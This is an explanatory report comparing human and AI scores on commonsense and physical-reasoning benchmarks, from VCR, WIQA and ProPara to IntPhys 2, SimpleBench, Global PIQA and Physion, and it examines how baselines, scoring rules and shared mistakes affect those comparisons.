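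OV-Grounding exactly matched the human score on the two steps combined. It scored 0.4 points higher than people on answers and 0.2 lower on rationales, but these differences are meaningless because people answered only 200 questions and 0.4 points is less than one question. The human score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points, so GPT4RoI might already have been level with people in 2023. OV-Grounding's creators entered it anonymously without linking to a paper, so outsiders can't check how they trained it.

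Stanford University's annual AI Index also used the 85% as its human baseline for visual commonsense reasoning. The 2024 edition reported a best score of 81.6% and listed this as one of the areas where AI still trailed people, but the 3.4-point gap was too small to support that conclusion.

### WIQA

Fine-tuned systems narrowed the gap on WIQA by 6 to 9 points in two years, but the test set changed, which complicates the comparison. The table combines results from Tandon and colleagues, Rajagopal and colleagues, and Zheng and Kordjamshidi's *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning* (2021). Every system in the table was fine-tuned on WIQA.

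| Year | System | Test set | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Version 1 | 73.80 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | EIGEN | Version 1 | 76.92 | 19.4 |
| 2020 | Logic-Guided | Version 1 | 78.50 | 17.8 |
| 2021 | RGN | Version 1 | 80.18 | 16.2 |
| 2020 | BERT, retrained | Version 2 | 75.19 | 21.1 |
| 2020 | QUARTET | Version 2 | 82.07 | 14.2 |
| 2021 | RGN, larger model | Version 2 | 82.46 | 13.8 |

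WIQA's test set has 3,993 questions in version 1 and 3,003 in version 2. Rajagopal and colleagues explain that WIQA's creators had removed questions with faulty explanations from the data they used. The 100 questions that people answered came from the original test set, so the 96.30% listed beside version 2 scores is the human score from version 1, slightly rounded.

This mismatch probably matters little. BERT and RoBERTa score 1.4 and 0.6 points higher on version 2, while REM-Net and RGN score 1.3 and 0.2 points lower. People would probably also score about the same on both versions.

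RGN selects the ten most important words in the question and the ten most important in the paragraph, then searches for useful pairs among them. Logic-Guided adds training questions that follow logically from existing ones. Increasing the size of the underlying model helped about as much as these ideas. Replacing the base version of RoBERTa with the large one raised RGN's score by 2.5 points and REM-Net's by 3.8. With the large version, RGN scored 2.4 points higher than REM-Net.

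Questions about changes from outside the paragraph remained the hardest. BERT scored 56.1% on them in 2019, and RGN scored 68.6% in 2021. People probably scored between 91% and 100%, judging from the 11 mistakes they made in total, so the gap was still between 22 and 31 points.

No system in this series passed the human score. Researchers have since tested large language models on WIQA questions, but in altered forms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses only 212 questions, half about changes mentioned in the paragraph and half about changes it doesn't mention. The researchers found many of the original questions ambiguous or ungrammatical, including one that asks how having less DNA available will affect "hurting the DNA to replicate properly". They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite every question.

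These 212 questions leave out the "no effect" category, on which the older systems did best. The rewriting prompt also included the correct answer, so the new wording could hint at it. The clearer wording might help people too. A score on these questions therefore can't be compared with the 96.33%.

*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) keeps WIQA's paragraphs but offers only two choices, "more" and "less", which raises chance accuracy from 33% to 50%. Its prompt also has to explain how to read the questions. For example, if less water leads to a less intense water cycle, the right answer to "how will it affect a less intense water cycle" is "more". A fine-tuned model learns this convention from thousands of examples. A model seeing the original questions for the first time might answer "less" even if it understands the water cycle,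 so part of any zero-shot gap on WIQA could come from the wording.

### ProPara

Progress on ProPara was slower, and researchers changed how they measured it within months of the first paper. The original score covers the "is", "when" and "where" questions. The later F1 score, for questions about the whole process, has no human baseline. *Procedural Text Understanding via Scene-Wise Evolution* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports both scores for most systems. All the systems in the table were trained on ProPara and scored on its test set.

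| Year | System | Original score (%) | Gap to people (points) | Later F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ProGlobal | 45.4 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| 2019 | KG-MRC | 46.6 | 33.1 | 57.6 |
| 2019 | NCET | 54.0 | 25.7 | 62.5 |
| 2020 | DYNAPRO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 65.5 |
| 2020 | KOALA | 57.5 | 22.2 | 70.4 |
| 2021 | TSLM | 58.3 | 21.4 | 68.6 |
| 2021 | REAL | 57.9 | 21.8 | 70.5 |
| 2022 | SGR | 59.2 | 20.5 | 72.2 |

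Comparisons between models sometimes depend on which of the two scores is used. KG-MRC was barely better than ProGlobal on the original score but almost six points better on the later one. TSLM beat KOALA on the original score and lost to it on the later one. SGR trails humans by 20.5 points when both are measured on the same score. Subtracting its 72.2 from the human 79.69% gives a gap of under eight points, but those two figures are not comparable.

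Even the later scores have shifted over time. ProGlobal scored 49.4 when the metric first appeared in 2018, but 51.9 in the 2022 table. The scoring program or the answer key probably changed in between.

SGR builds a diagram of where everything is and updates it after each sentence. Earlier systems tracked each thing separately, so they couldn't easily use the fact that water and minerals must be in the same place before they can combine. SGR also draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, but this added only 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 from starting with a pretrained BERT.

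| Question | People (%) | ProGlobal, 2018 (%) | SGR, 2022 (%) | Gap in 2022 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it created, destroyed or moved? | 91.7 | 63.0 | 79.9 | 11.8 |
| When? | 87.7 | 36.4 | 55.1 | 32.6 |
| Where? | 63.0 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 19.5 |

Scores rose most on the "when" questions, by 18.7 points, but the gap to human performance shrank most in proportion on the first type of question, from 28.7 points to 11.8. Always giving the most common answer scores 51.0% on that type. ProGlobal covered 29% of the distance from that baseline to the human score, and SGR covered 71%.

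The "when" questions make up 28% of the test but account for 44% of the remaining gap. The experts' marks probably helped people most on these questions, so some of the 20.5 points would probably disappear if people had only the text, as SGR does.

Researchers went on using ProPara after 2022, but they used it in several different ways:

- *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* (2023) proposes another set of metrics, meant to show the strengths and weaknesses of different models.
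- *CLMSM* (2023) averages the three question types equally. The matching human score is 80.76%, not 79.69%.
- *Order-Based Pre-training Strategies for Procedural Text Understanding* (2024) uses the dataset to test whether learning the correct order of steps helps a model track things.
- *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (2026) simplifies the task. A model only has to decide whether a location is known, unknown or non-existent, and whether each action creates something, destroys it or does neither.

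The last version doesn't require the model to name a location at all, so it avoids the questions on which people scored worst.

### Saturation and abandonment

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to each other, or to the maximum, that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. PIQA is saturated for the strongest models. Two models scoring 95.0% and 95.2% would differ by about four validation questions, fewer than the number that might have doubtful answers. PIQA can still measure progress among small models scoring between 70% and 85%.

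The leading commercial developers have largely stopped reporting PIQA scores. LLM Reference lists scores for 21 models, none of them a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some developers instead report scores on the newer, multilingual *Global PIQA*. The site LLM Stats lists 11 models for that test, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 93.4%. *Global PIQA* scores can't fill the gap in PIQA's history because the questions are different.

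Interest in VCR fell in 2023, before any system had reached the human score, when the best score was still several points lower. The leaderboard has 34 entries from 2019, 16 from 2020, 33 from 2021 and 24 from 2022, but only 5 from 2023 and 7 from 2024. As of April 2026, the latest entry was OV-Grounding's, from July 2024. A likely reason for the drop is that researchers were moving to general models, which they could test on many benchmarks by changing the prompt, whereas VCR's hidden answers meant they had to submit predictions and wait for a score.

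Newer benchmarks go through the same stages faster. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions introduced in 2023, rose 48.9 points by 2024. Systems took more than five and a half years to gain 41 points on VCR.

Researchers abandoned WIQA and ProPara while people were still ahead. No published model score beats the human score on either benchmark, but this is weak evidence about current models. The best systems in both series used language models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and no 2025 or 2026 model appears to have a public score on either full test. The same is true of VCR, where GPT-4's result from March 2023 is the only few-shot entry.

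Current models would very likely beat the 2021 and 2022 records, though the margin is unknown. The closest evidence for ProPara is Drożdż and Heilbron's study, in which the two largest models beat people at tracking objects through short stories. Such a model could still lose many points on ProPara because locations are graded strictly.

Outdated results tables also stay online. The *Common sense* page of NLP-progress still lists R2C as the best system on VCR, with 44.0% against 85.0% for people, which was the gap in November 2018.

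## On which newer tests do people still lead?

People were far ahead in the latest published scores on video tests of physical events, and they probably still lead on everyday questions in many less common languages. They have mostly lost their lead on text puzzles, and by September 2026 a model had passed the human score on SimpleBench. Researchers haven't measured human performance on some of the new tests.

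### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by timing how long they look at possible and impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for AI models, using 1,416 computer-generated clips of about 10 seconds each. Each impossible clip breaks one of four rules: objects keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and can't pass through each other.

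The clips come in sets of four, which removes the simplest shortcuts. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in it.

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A model that uses only the brick or only the ball's path is right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so it has to combine the two. It also has to remember what was there when an obstacle or a camera movement hides part of the action.

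To get the human score, the researchers had three people rate each clip from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible) and took a majority vote. Nobody rated more than 96 clips, so at least 45 people took part. Raters first watched ten clips of possible events to get used to the animation. The vote was right on 96.4% of the 1,012 clips in the main set and 92.4% of the 344 in the held-out set, whose answers Meta keeps private. If the raters' mistakes were independent, a single rater would have scored about 89% and 83%.

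The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% and 56.4%. It learns by predicting parts of videos and can't answer questions, so the researchers measured how far each clip departed from its predictions and treated a larger error as greater surprise. Its scores all match a whole number of correct pairs, such as 291 out of 506, which suggests they tested it on pairs of matching clips, while people judged each clip by itself. Comparing two clips is easier than judging one, so the real gap is probably wider than the 39 points in the main results.

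Each model's main-set score is also the best of about a dozen runs. On the held-out set, where each model was run only once, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Random guessing would average 86 and would get at least 97 about 5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that watched the clips and answered yes or no, did about as well as V-JEPA 2.

The older IntPhys test, which has much simpler scenes, no longer separates people from models. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on it but 53.8% on the new one.

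### Near-identical videos with opposite answers

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method on a larger scale. Its test, MVPBench, has 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine sources, including robot footage and film from body-worn cameras. Each question comes with two videos that look almost the same but need opposite answers. As on MMVP, a model has to get both right, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the videos scores zero because it gives the same answer twice.

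People scored 92.9%, and the best openly available model scored 40.2%. According to The Decoder's *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning*, V-JEPA 2 then reached 44.5%, which is 48 points below the human score.

Scoring by pairs makes this gap look bigger than it would on single videos. If mistakes on the two videos in a pair are independent, a model that gets 44.5% of pairs right gets about 67% of single videos right, and people who get 92.9% of pairs right get about 96%. The gap would then be around 30 points, which is still large, but the 48-point gap can't be compared directly with PIQA's 15.7 because the two tests are scored differently.

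### What will happen next?

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses real videos that people filmed with wearable cameras while playing sports, cooking and repairing bicycles. Sixteen people wrote questions about the videos, such as which way the climber will move next, and AI models wrote four wrong options for each question. Each question has a second version with the wrong options reworded and all the options in a different order, and a model must get both versions right.

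The researchers also gave the questions to a language model that couldn't see the videos, and removed the questions it answered correctly in both versions, about 39%. After a round of human checks, 273 people with no training for the task answered the remaining questions. Fifteen people answered each version, and nobody saw both. The researchers then dropped the 14% of questions on which the most common human answer differed from the answer key.

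People scored 84.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.7%, a gap of 23 points, but the two scores almost certainly follow different rules. Gemini had to get both versions right, while the human score appears to be single-person accuracy on single questions. The evidence is the human score on hard questions, which is 60.1%. The researchers classed a question as hard if between 37% and 70% of people answered it correctly, so that score would probably be closer to 40% if people had also needed both versions right.

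Foss and colleagues found that models score 10% to 12% lower under the paired rule. If those are percentage points and Gemini is typical, it got about 73% of single questions right, and the like-for-like gap is about 12 points, half the published one. If people were instead scored by majority vote, as in IntPhys 2, they would get 100%, because the researchers kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right. The gap would then be about 38 points.

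Gemini was also tested under worse conditions than the people were. The researchers switched off its ability to reason before answering and gave it only 10 still frames from each clip, or about one every two and a half seconds for the average 25-second clip. It is hard to see which way somebody is leaning from frames that far apart, which may help explain why Gemini trailed by 38 points on questions about what happens next but by only 15 on questions about what the video showed.

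Some CausalVQA questions can still be answered through shortcuts, despite the filtering. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered 58% of a set of easy CausalVQA questions with the video and 41% without it, where guessing would score 20%. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that people and strong models can answer some questions from a single frame.

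| Test | Human (%) | Best model, 2025 (%) | Gap (points) | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, main set | 96.4 | 57.5 | 38.9 | 16% |
| IntPhys 2, held-out set | 92.4 | 56.4 | 36.0 | 15% |
| MVPBench | 92.9 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 29% |
| CausalVQA, as published | 84.8 | 61.7 | 23.1 | Rules differ |
| CausalVQA, single questions (estimate) | 84.8 | about 73 | about 12 | about 82% |

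### Video tests in 2026

Scores for the strongest models of 2026 on these three tests are hard to find, although Meta's *Leaderboard* accepts results for all of them. Researchers mostly use the tests to study how particular methods work. For example, *PhysMRV* (2026) evaluates a technique for judging physical plausibility on the main set of IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) looks for physical knowledge inside models that process only video. These models can't read questions, so the researchers turned MVPBench into a simpler judgement of whether each clip is plausible. Scores on that version aren't comparable with the human score of 92.9%.

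Other video tests from 2026 suggest that the gap hasn't closed. *SCP* (2026) tests whether models can tell where things will be after the part of a video they see, or where they were before it. It covers 23 models and reports that people do substantially better.

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), from September, reports surprisingly poor model performance on three tasks, but its human scores are modest too.

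| Task | Chance (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal frame retrieval | 25 | 44 |
| Future prediction | 25 | 80 |
| Causal memory distortion | 50 | 80 |

The researchers use these scores mainly to show that the questions are answerable. But on frame retrieval, people score only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, so a model could easily beat them and still be bad at the task.

### SimpleBench

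SimpleBench has 213 text questions, each with six options, covering space and time, social situations, and trick wording. In 2024 its website stated that people "can score 90%+", while leading models got less than 50%. But the nine people its creators tested averaged 83.7%. According to Tabbit, a website that collects benchmark results, all nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions.

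SimpleBench listed the first two models in this table, and SimpleBench's page from mid-2026 listed Claude Fable. The newest score comes from Tabbit.

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Gap (points) | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 37% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 76.4 | 7.3 | 89% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 81.9 | 1.8 | 97% |
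| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6 | −2.9 | 104% |

This comparison is fairer than most because the human and model scores are both averages of single attempts, with no voting or picking of the best run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that each model answers every question five times and the published score is the average.

The human baseline is weak because the sample is small. Nine people with 25 questions each gave about 225 answers, so the margin of error is about five points either way, and more if their abilities differed much. Claude Fable 5.1 is level with these people or slightly ahead. It would still appear to be behind if the table had kept the 90% figure from 2024, so measuring human performance changed the comparison.

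### BrainBench has no human score

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) is a set of 100 short puzzles, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be returned. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

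The abstract describes these as questions that "any human would answer correctly in seconds". But Tang didn't test any people, and lists the lack of a formal human baseline as a limitation. The best model scored 19.7 points below a perfect score, but its gap to people is unknown because they might also miss some questions.

They would probably share some of it, because the key is debatable even in the examples that Tang chose to print:

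- One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The key says sail, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail.
- Another asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet is down. The key says call, but most people could search on their phone's mobile connection.

All eight models also failed the same three questions on every attempt. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but the questions could equally have wrong answer keys, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask twenty people. SimpleBench's creators were similarly confident, and the people they tested then scored at least six points below what they had claimed. If people did as well on BrainBench as on SimpleBench, they would lead Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points.

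GPT-4o scored 0% on the rental car category, where choosing at random between walking and driving would score about 50%. So it wasn't guessing, but consistently chose to walk, which usually makes sense for a short distance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on the same category.

Tang also reports how many questions a model answers correctly on every attempt. The best model did so on 74 of 100. The paper describes ten attempts per question, but its results table counts 300 answers, or three per question. The figure would probably have been lower with ten attempts.

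### Levers, falling balls and inertia

*PhysicsMind* uses multiple-choice questions about images to test three ideas from a high-school physics textbook: centre of mass, lever balance and Newton's first law. It includes both filmed tabletop experiments and simulations. Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on centre of mass (70.0%) and levers (76.2%), while the smaller o4-mini did best on Newton's first law, with 85.0% against GPT-5's 77.5%.

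Mak and colleagues compare these results with the 25% expected from random guessing, and the benchmark appears to have no human score. People might not score close to 100%. Most adults can tell that a ball won't roll through a brick, but working out which way a lever tips with different weights at different distances takes some school physics, which many people have forgotten.

The scores are also imprecise. They are all consistent with about 20 questions in each of six subtypes, so 85.0% is 34 right answers out of 40 and 77.5% is 31. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models' physical understanding is specialised rather than general, because no single model leads in all three areas. But GPT-5 leads in two areas and trails by only three questions in the third, which is weak evidence of specialisation.

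The Visual Physics Comprehension Test, a simpler test of the same kind, does have a human score. The task is to predict which of three buckets a ball will land in after it rolls down a series of ramps. According to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, three volunteers each got all 100 problems right, so a model can match their score but not beat it.

### Everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties

PIQA's questions came from English-speaking crowdworkers. For *Global PIQA*, more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote new ones. The benchmark has two parts:

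- **A culturally specific part**, with 100 two-option questions in each of 136 language varieties. The contributors wrote them directly in each language, and about 60% refer to local food, customs, traditions and so on.
- **A translated part**, with 103 four-option questions in 131 varieties. These avoid local references, so they allow comparisons between languages.

The best commercial models average above 90% on both parts, but the most accurate one scores 68 points higher in its best language than in its worst. On the translated questions, where guessing would score 25%, no model got more than 33% in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, two Nigerian languages.

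The translated questions are the same in every language, so a model that can answer them in English but not in Ekpeye presumably knows the physical facts and can't read Ekpeye well enough to use them. The problem is different in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy.

| Language | Translated part, best model (%) | Share of the way from chance to perfect | Local part, best model (%) | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
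|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92 | 89% | 72 | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 93% | 76 | 52% |

Here the models read the language well but miss much of what its speakers know. Part of the drop may come from the questions, because each group of authors wrote its own set and some sets are harder than others.

None of these figures is a gap between people and models, because native speakers checked every question, which is a different task from answering it. Test takers don't see the answer key, and their mistakes lower the human score, whereas checkers see which answer the author marked as correct, and somebody fixes the question if they decide that answer is wrong. In the final round of checks, contributors changed 7.3% of the culturally specific questions. In a human test, anyone who disagreed with the key on those questions would have lost points.

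The checkers were also unusual, since most were language researchers and many had written the questions. One group guarded against this by reading its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. The informal human average of 95.1% is the closest thing to a baseline. If Ekpeye speakers scored similarly on the translated questions, they would be about 60 points ahead of the best model.

A proper baseline would also require deciding whom to ask. The contributors aimed for questions that an average native speaker could answer, but speakers of the same language can live in places with different habits. The benchmark's definition of a culturally specific question includes those whose right answer probably varies by region because of local laws or customs. Someone from another region could therefore be marked wrong for an answer that is correct where they live.

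Even some questions without local references relied on distinctions that were treated as common knowledge in the English pilot but are missing from the vocabulary of other languages. At least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", so the organisers dropped a question about sugar that relied on the difference. The Ekpeye version lost two more questions because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west.

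### How quickly the gaps closed

People still lead mostly on tasks that require following events through a video, and on tasks in languages with little written text for models to learn from. Models have caught up fastest on puzzles written in English. On SimpleBench, the best model went from 42 points behind people to a small lead in about two years, while catching up took about seven years on PIQA and more than five and a half on VCR.

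The difference in speed is partly because SimpleBench's human score is an average of individuals, while the other two are majority votes. Models had probably matched a typical single worker on PIQA by 2021, also about two years after the benchmark appeared.

Results on BrainBench depend heavily on which models the researchers include. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, while GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 70.7%. A paper that tested only GPT-4o would have reported that models fail most of these puzzles, and that finding would have been out of date within two years.

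Some papers still make the broad claim. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) has the subtitle "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not". The study had 86 Turkish speakers read ambiguous sentences, such as one about the bodyguard of a model who ran away from reporters. Turkish grammar allows either person to have run, but common sense suggests it was the model. People's choices followed common sense, while those of three language models did so weakly or not at all.

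The largest of those three models had about 30 billion parameters and used about 3 billion at a time, and another was a Turkish version of the 2019 GPT-2 design. People answered a direct question about who did what, while the researchers scored the models by the probability each model gave to two possible continuations, a method that can badly understate what a model knows. Much stronger models were available when the paper came out, and its results don't show how they would have done.

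## Do equal scores mean equal ability?

Equal scores don't necessarily mean equal ability. Two test-takers can each answer 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and still disagree on 50 of them, if they miss entirely different questions. On Physion, a test of predicting what objects will do, a video model came within a percentage point of people's accuracy but disagreed with most people on about a quarter of the clips. Whether this matters depends on how much people differ from each other, and on whether the model would still do well if the questions changed.

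### Will the two objects touch?

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) simulates eight kinds of scene with simple toy-like objects, including rows of dominoes, towers, containers, rolling objects and falling cloth. Each clip has a red object and a yellow one, and the question is whether they will touch before everything comes to rest. They do in half the clips, so guessing scores 50%.

The researchers recruited 800 people through Prolific, about 100 for each kind of scene. Each person practised on ten simpler clips, seeing how each one ended, and then judged 150 clips. For each of these, they saw the opening frame for two seconds, with the two objects flashing, and then only the first 1.5 seconds of a clip that lasts at least five seconds. The screen then went blank and they answered yes or no.

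People averaged only about 74%, largely because 1.5 seconds often isn't enough to tell what will happen. In some clips, other objects hide the important part of the scene. In others, an object is teetering on an edge, and a tiny change in its starting position would reverse the outcome. People scored below 33% on a tenth of the clips, much worse than guessing, probably because they made the sensible prediction and then something unlikely happened.

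### Similar accuracy on different clips

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, compared these human answers with those of three models, the best of which was Meta's V-JEPA 2. They left each model unchanged and trained a small network, called a probe, to turn the model's internal representation of a clip into a yes or a no. They trained the probe eight times on about 8,000 labelled clips, each time from a different random starting point.

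V-JEPA 2 averaged 73.2%, against 74.2% for people. A positive gap in the table means that people did better.

| Scene | People (%) | V-JEPA 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 63.8 | 75.6 | −11.8 |
| Containers | 76.0 | 80.8 | −4.8 |
| Towers | 75.5 | 80.3 | −4.8 |
| Collisions | 80.3 | 83.8 | −3.5 |
| Dropped objects | 74.0 | 69.7 | 4.3 |
| Cloth | 67.7 | 60.9 | 6.8 |
| Dominoes | 68.7 | 58.2 | 10.5 |
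| Rolling and sliding | 87.7 | 75.9 | 11.8 |
| All scenes | 74.2 | 73.2 | 1.0 |

The overall gap is small because larger gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The average gap is 7.3 points if we ignore which side is ahead. Li and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the rolling and sliding result, because some of those clips depend on how the simulator draws a ledge. The probe's lead on linked objects may partly reflect practice, since it had about 1,000 labelled clips of each kind of scene and people had ten simple ones.

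The majority answer from V-JEPA 2's eight runs differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips. When the researchers split the human raters at random into two halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8%. The simulator determines the correct answers, so faulty answer keys are less likely to explain some of the disagreement here than on many other benchmarks.

Comparing the model with the 4.8% disagreement between the two halves makes it look more unusual than it is. Each half contains about 50 people, and taking their majority answer hides individual mistakes, so the halves agree far more often than two individuals would. A fairer comparison is how often one person differs from the human majority, which we can estimate. The majority was wrong on roughly a fifth of the clips, and an average person was right on 30.7% of those. On the other clips, an average person must have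 been wrong about 15% of the time to produce the overall score, so a typical person differs from the majority on about 18% of all clips. V-JEPA 2 differs from the majority about one and a half times as often as a typical person does, though five and a half times as often as the two halves differ from each other.

The same estimate implies that a majority vote of people would score about 80%. If Physion scored people by majority vote, as PIQA does, they would be about seven points ahead of V-JEPA 2.

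On the clips that most people got wrong, V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%, almost 20 points above people. Random guessing would have beaten people by about as much, because the group contains only clips that most people failed. The gap therefore isn't evidence of better physical reasoning.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate test-takers agree often just because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured how much more often two test-takers are right and wrong on the same questions than their accuracy alone would predict. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should match on this share of questions:

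$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

As before, kappa is (observed agreement − $P_e$) / (1 − $P_e$). In the table, a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, so $P_e$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The last column shows kappa if we ignore accuracy and compare only their yes and no answers, which would match half the time if both answered at random.

| Their mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement (%) | Kappa for mistakes | Kappa for answers |
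|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly shared | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 32 | 68 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Never shared | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues report the kind of kappa in the last column, which was 0.48 between V-JEPA 2 and people and 0.91 between the two halves of the human group. Accuracy alone can produce a kappa of 0.36 on this measure, so 0.48 shows less overlap than it seems to. If the human majority is right on 80% of clips and the model's majority on about 74%, the kappa for mistakes is about 0.85 between the two human halves and about 0.26 between the model and people, so the model shares some of people's mistakes but far from all of them.

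Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. For example, two sorting programs can use different steps yet always produce the same list. On two of their three image experiments, the overlap in mistakes between people and image classifiers was close to zero, while the classifiers overlapped strongly with each other. *LAION-C* (2025), a later image test, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

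But people also make different mistakes from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, the kappa between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some pairs of people shared as few mistakes as a person and a model often do. How closely models match people also depends on which people we choose, since Kang and colleagues found that the stronger models' mistakes resembled those of people who had unlimited time with the image.

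A model can also make different mistakes from people because it has better information. Bear and colleagues gave some models the exact position of every object, including parts hidden from viewers. These models matched people's accuracy on many kinds of scene, but on the clips that fooled people, the models' answers were unrelated to people's.

### How much the Physion result shows

Li and colleagues suggest that people imagine how a scene will unfold, while the models rely more on patterns in what is visible. Measurements of each scene from before the clip was cut off did not help predict where people and models would disagree, but measurements of what happened afterwards explained about 29% of the variation. This fits their explanation, but the later measurements are closely tied to the correct answer, so they would probably help predict many kinds of mistake. The researchers say that their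 evidence is correlational and doesn't show how the models work internally.

It also comes from only three models, all with about 300 million parameters, and larger or fine-tuned ones could behave differently. The probe may also have contributed. It scored 90.6% on its training clips and 73.2% on new ones, so it had memorised a good deal, and V-JEPA 2 may contain useful information that the probe didn't learn to extract.

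The researchers repeated the comparison on Physion++, a follow-up test in which the viewer has to work out hidden properties such as mass and friction. V-JEPA 2 scored 70.4% and disagreed with the human majority on 50.1% of clips. This looks like a much bigger difference in method, but it could also mean people found the test very hard. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to people's, that disagreement rate would mean the human majority was right only about half the time.

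### Right once, or right every time?

Two test-takers with the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) announced a Google benchmark in November 2026 that measures how reliably models answer questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming.

Four people answered each candidate question without a calculator, web search or AI. Keeping only the questions that at least three of them answered correctly raised single-person accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. Later checks removed ambiguous or faulty questions but did not change this accuracy.

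Some of that increase is luck, since the same answers determined both which questions stayed and how well people scored. If everyone had an 80.3% chance of solving each candidate question, keeping only those that at least three people solved would still raise the score to 87.6%. Four new people would therefore probably score below 90.8% on the final questions.

Each final question also has three variants, with changes such as different names or reordered clauses. The 18 models in the main comparison tried every version six times. The strictest score is the chance that four randomly chosen attempts at each of the four versions, 16 in total, are all correct. One mistake in six attempts lowers a model's score on that version to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the mistake.

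The five most reliable models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. A drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance on every try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models do better than that because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions.

We can't say whether people are more consistent than models, because they answered only the original questions, once each. If their 9.2% error rate were spread evenly over all attempts, they would get 16 attempts in a row right about 21% of the time. If each person always failed the same questions and no others, they would do so about 91% of the time. The models' 85.8% therefore isn't comparable to people's 90.8%. On a single try, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than people.

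People and models also had difficulty with different kinds of questions. People scored lowest on questions about mathematics and following rules (76%) and highest on questions about images (84%). Models scored 98% on the first group and 83% on the second. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The human figures cover all 315 candidate questions and the model figures cover only the final ones, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Working without a calculator probably also made the mathematics harder for people.

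These results say very little about physical commonsense, because only four of the 136 question families are about it.

### Two readings of a matched score

On one reading, a model that scores as well as people has the ability that the test measures, however it gets its answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that we shouldn't dismiss a model's ability because it works in a non-human way. A calculator, for example, can multiply even though it doesn't do it as people do. The paper also argues that models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from testing whether a model understands that someone can hold a false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer.

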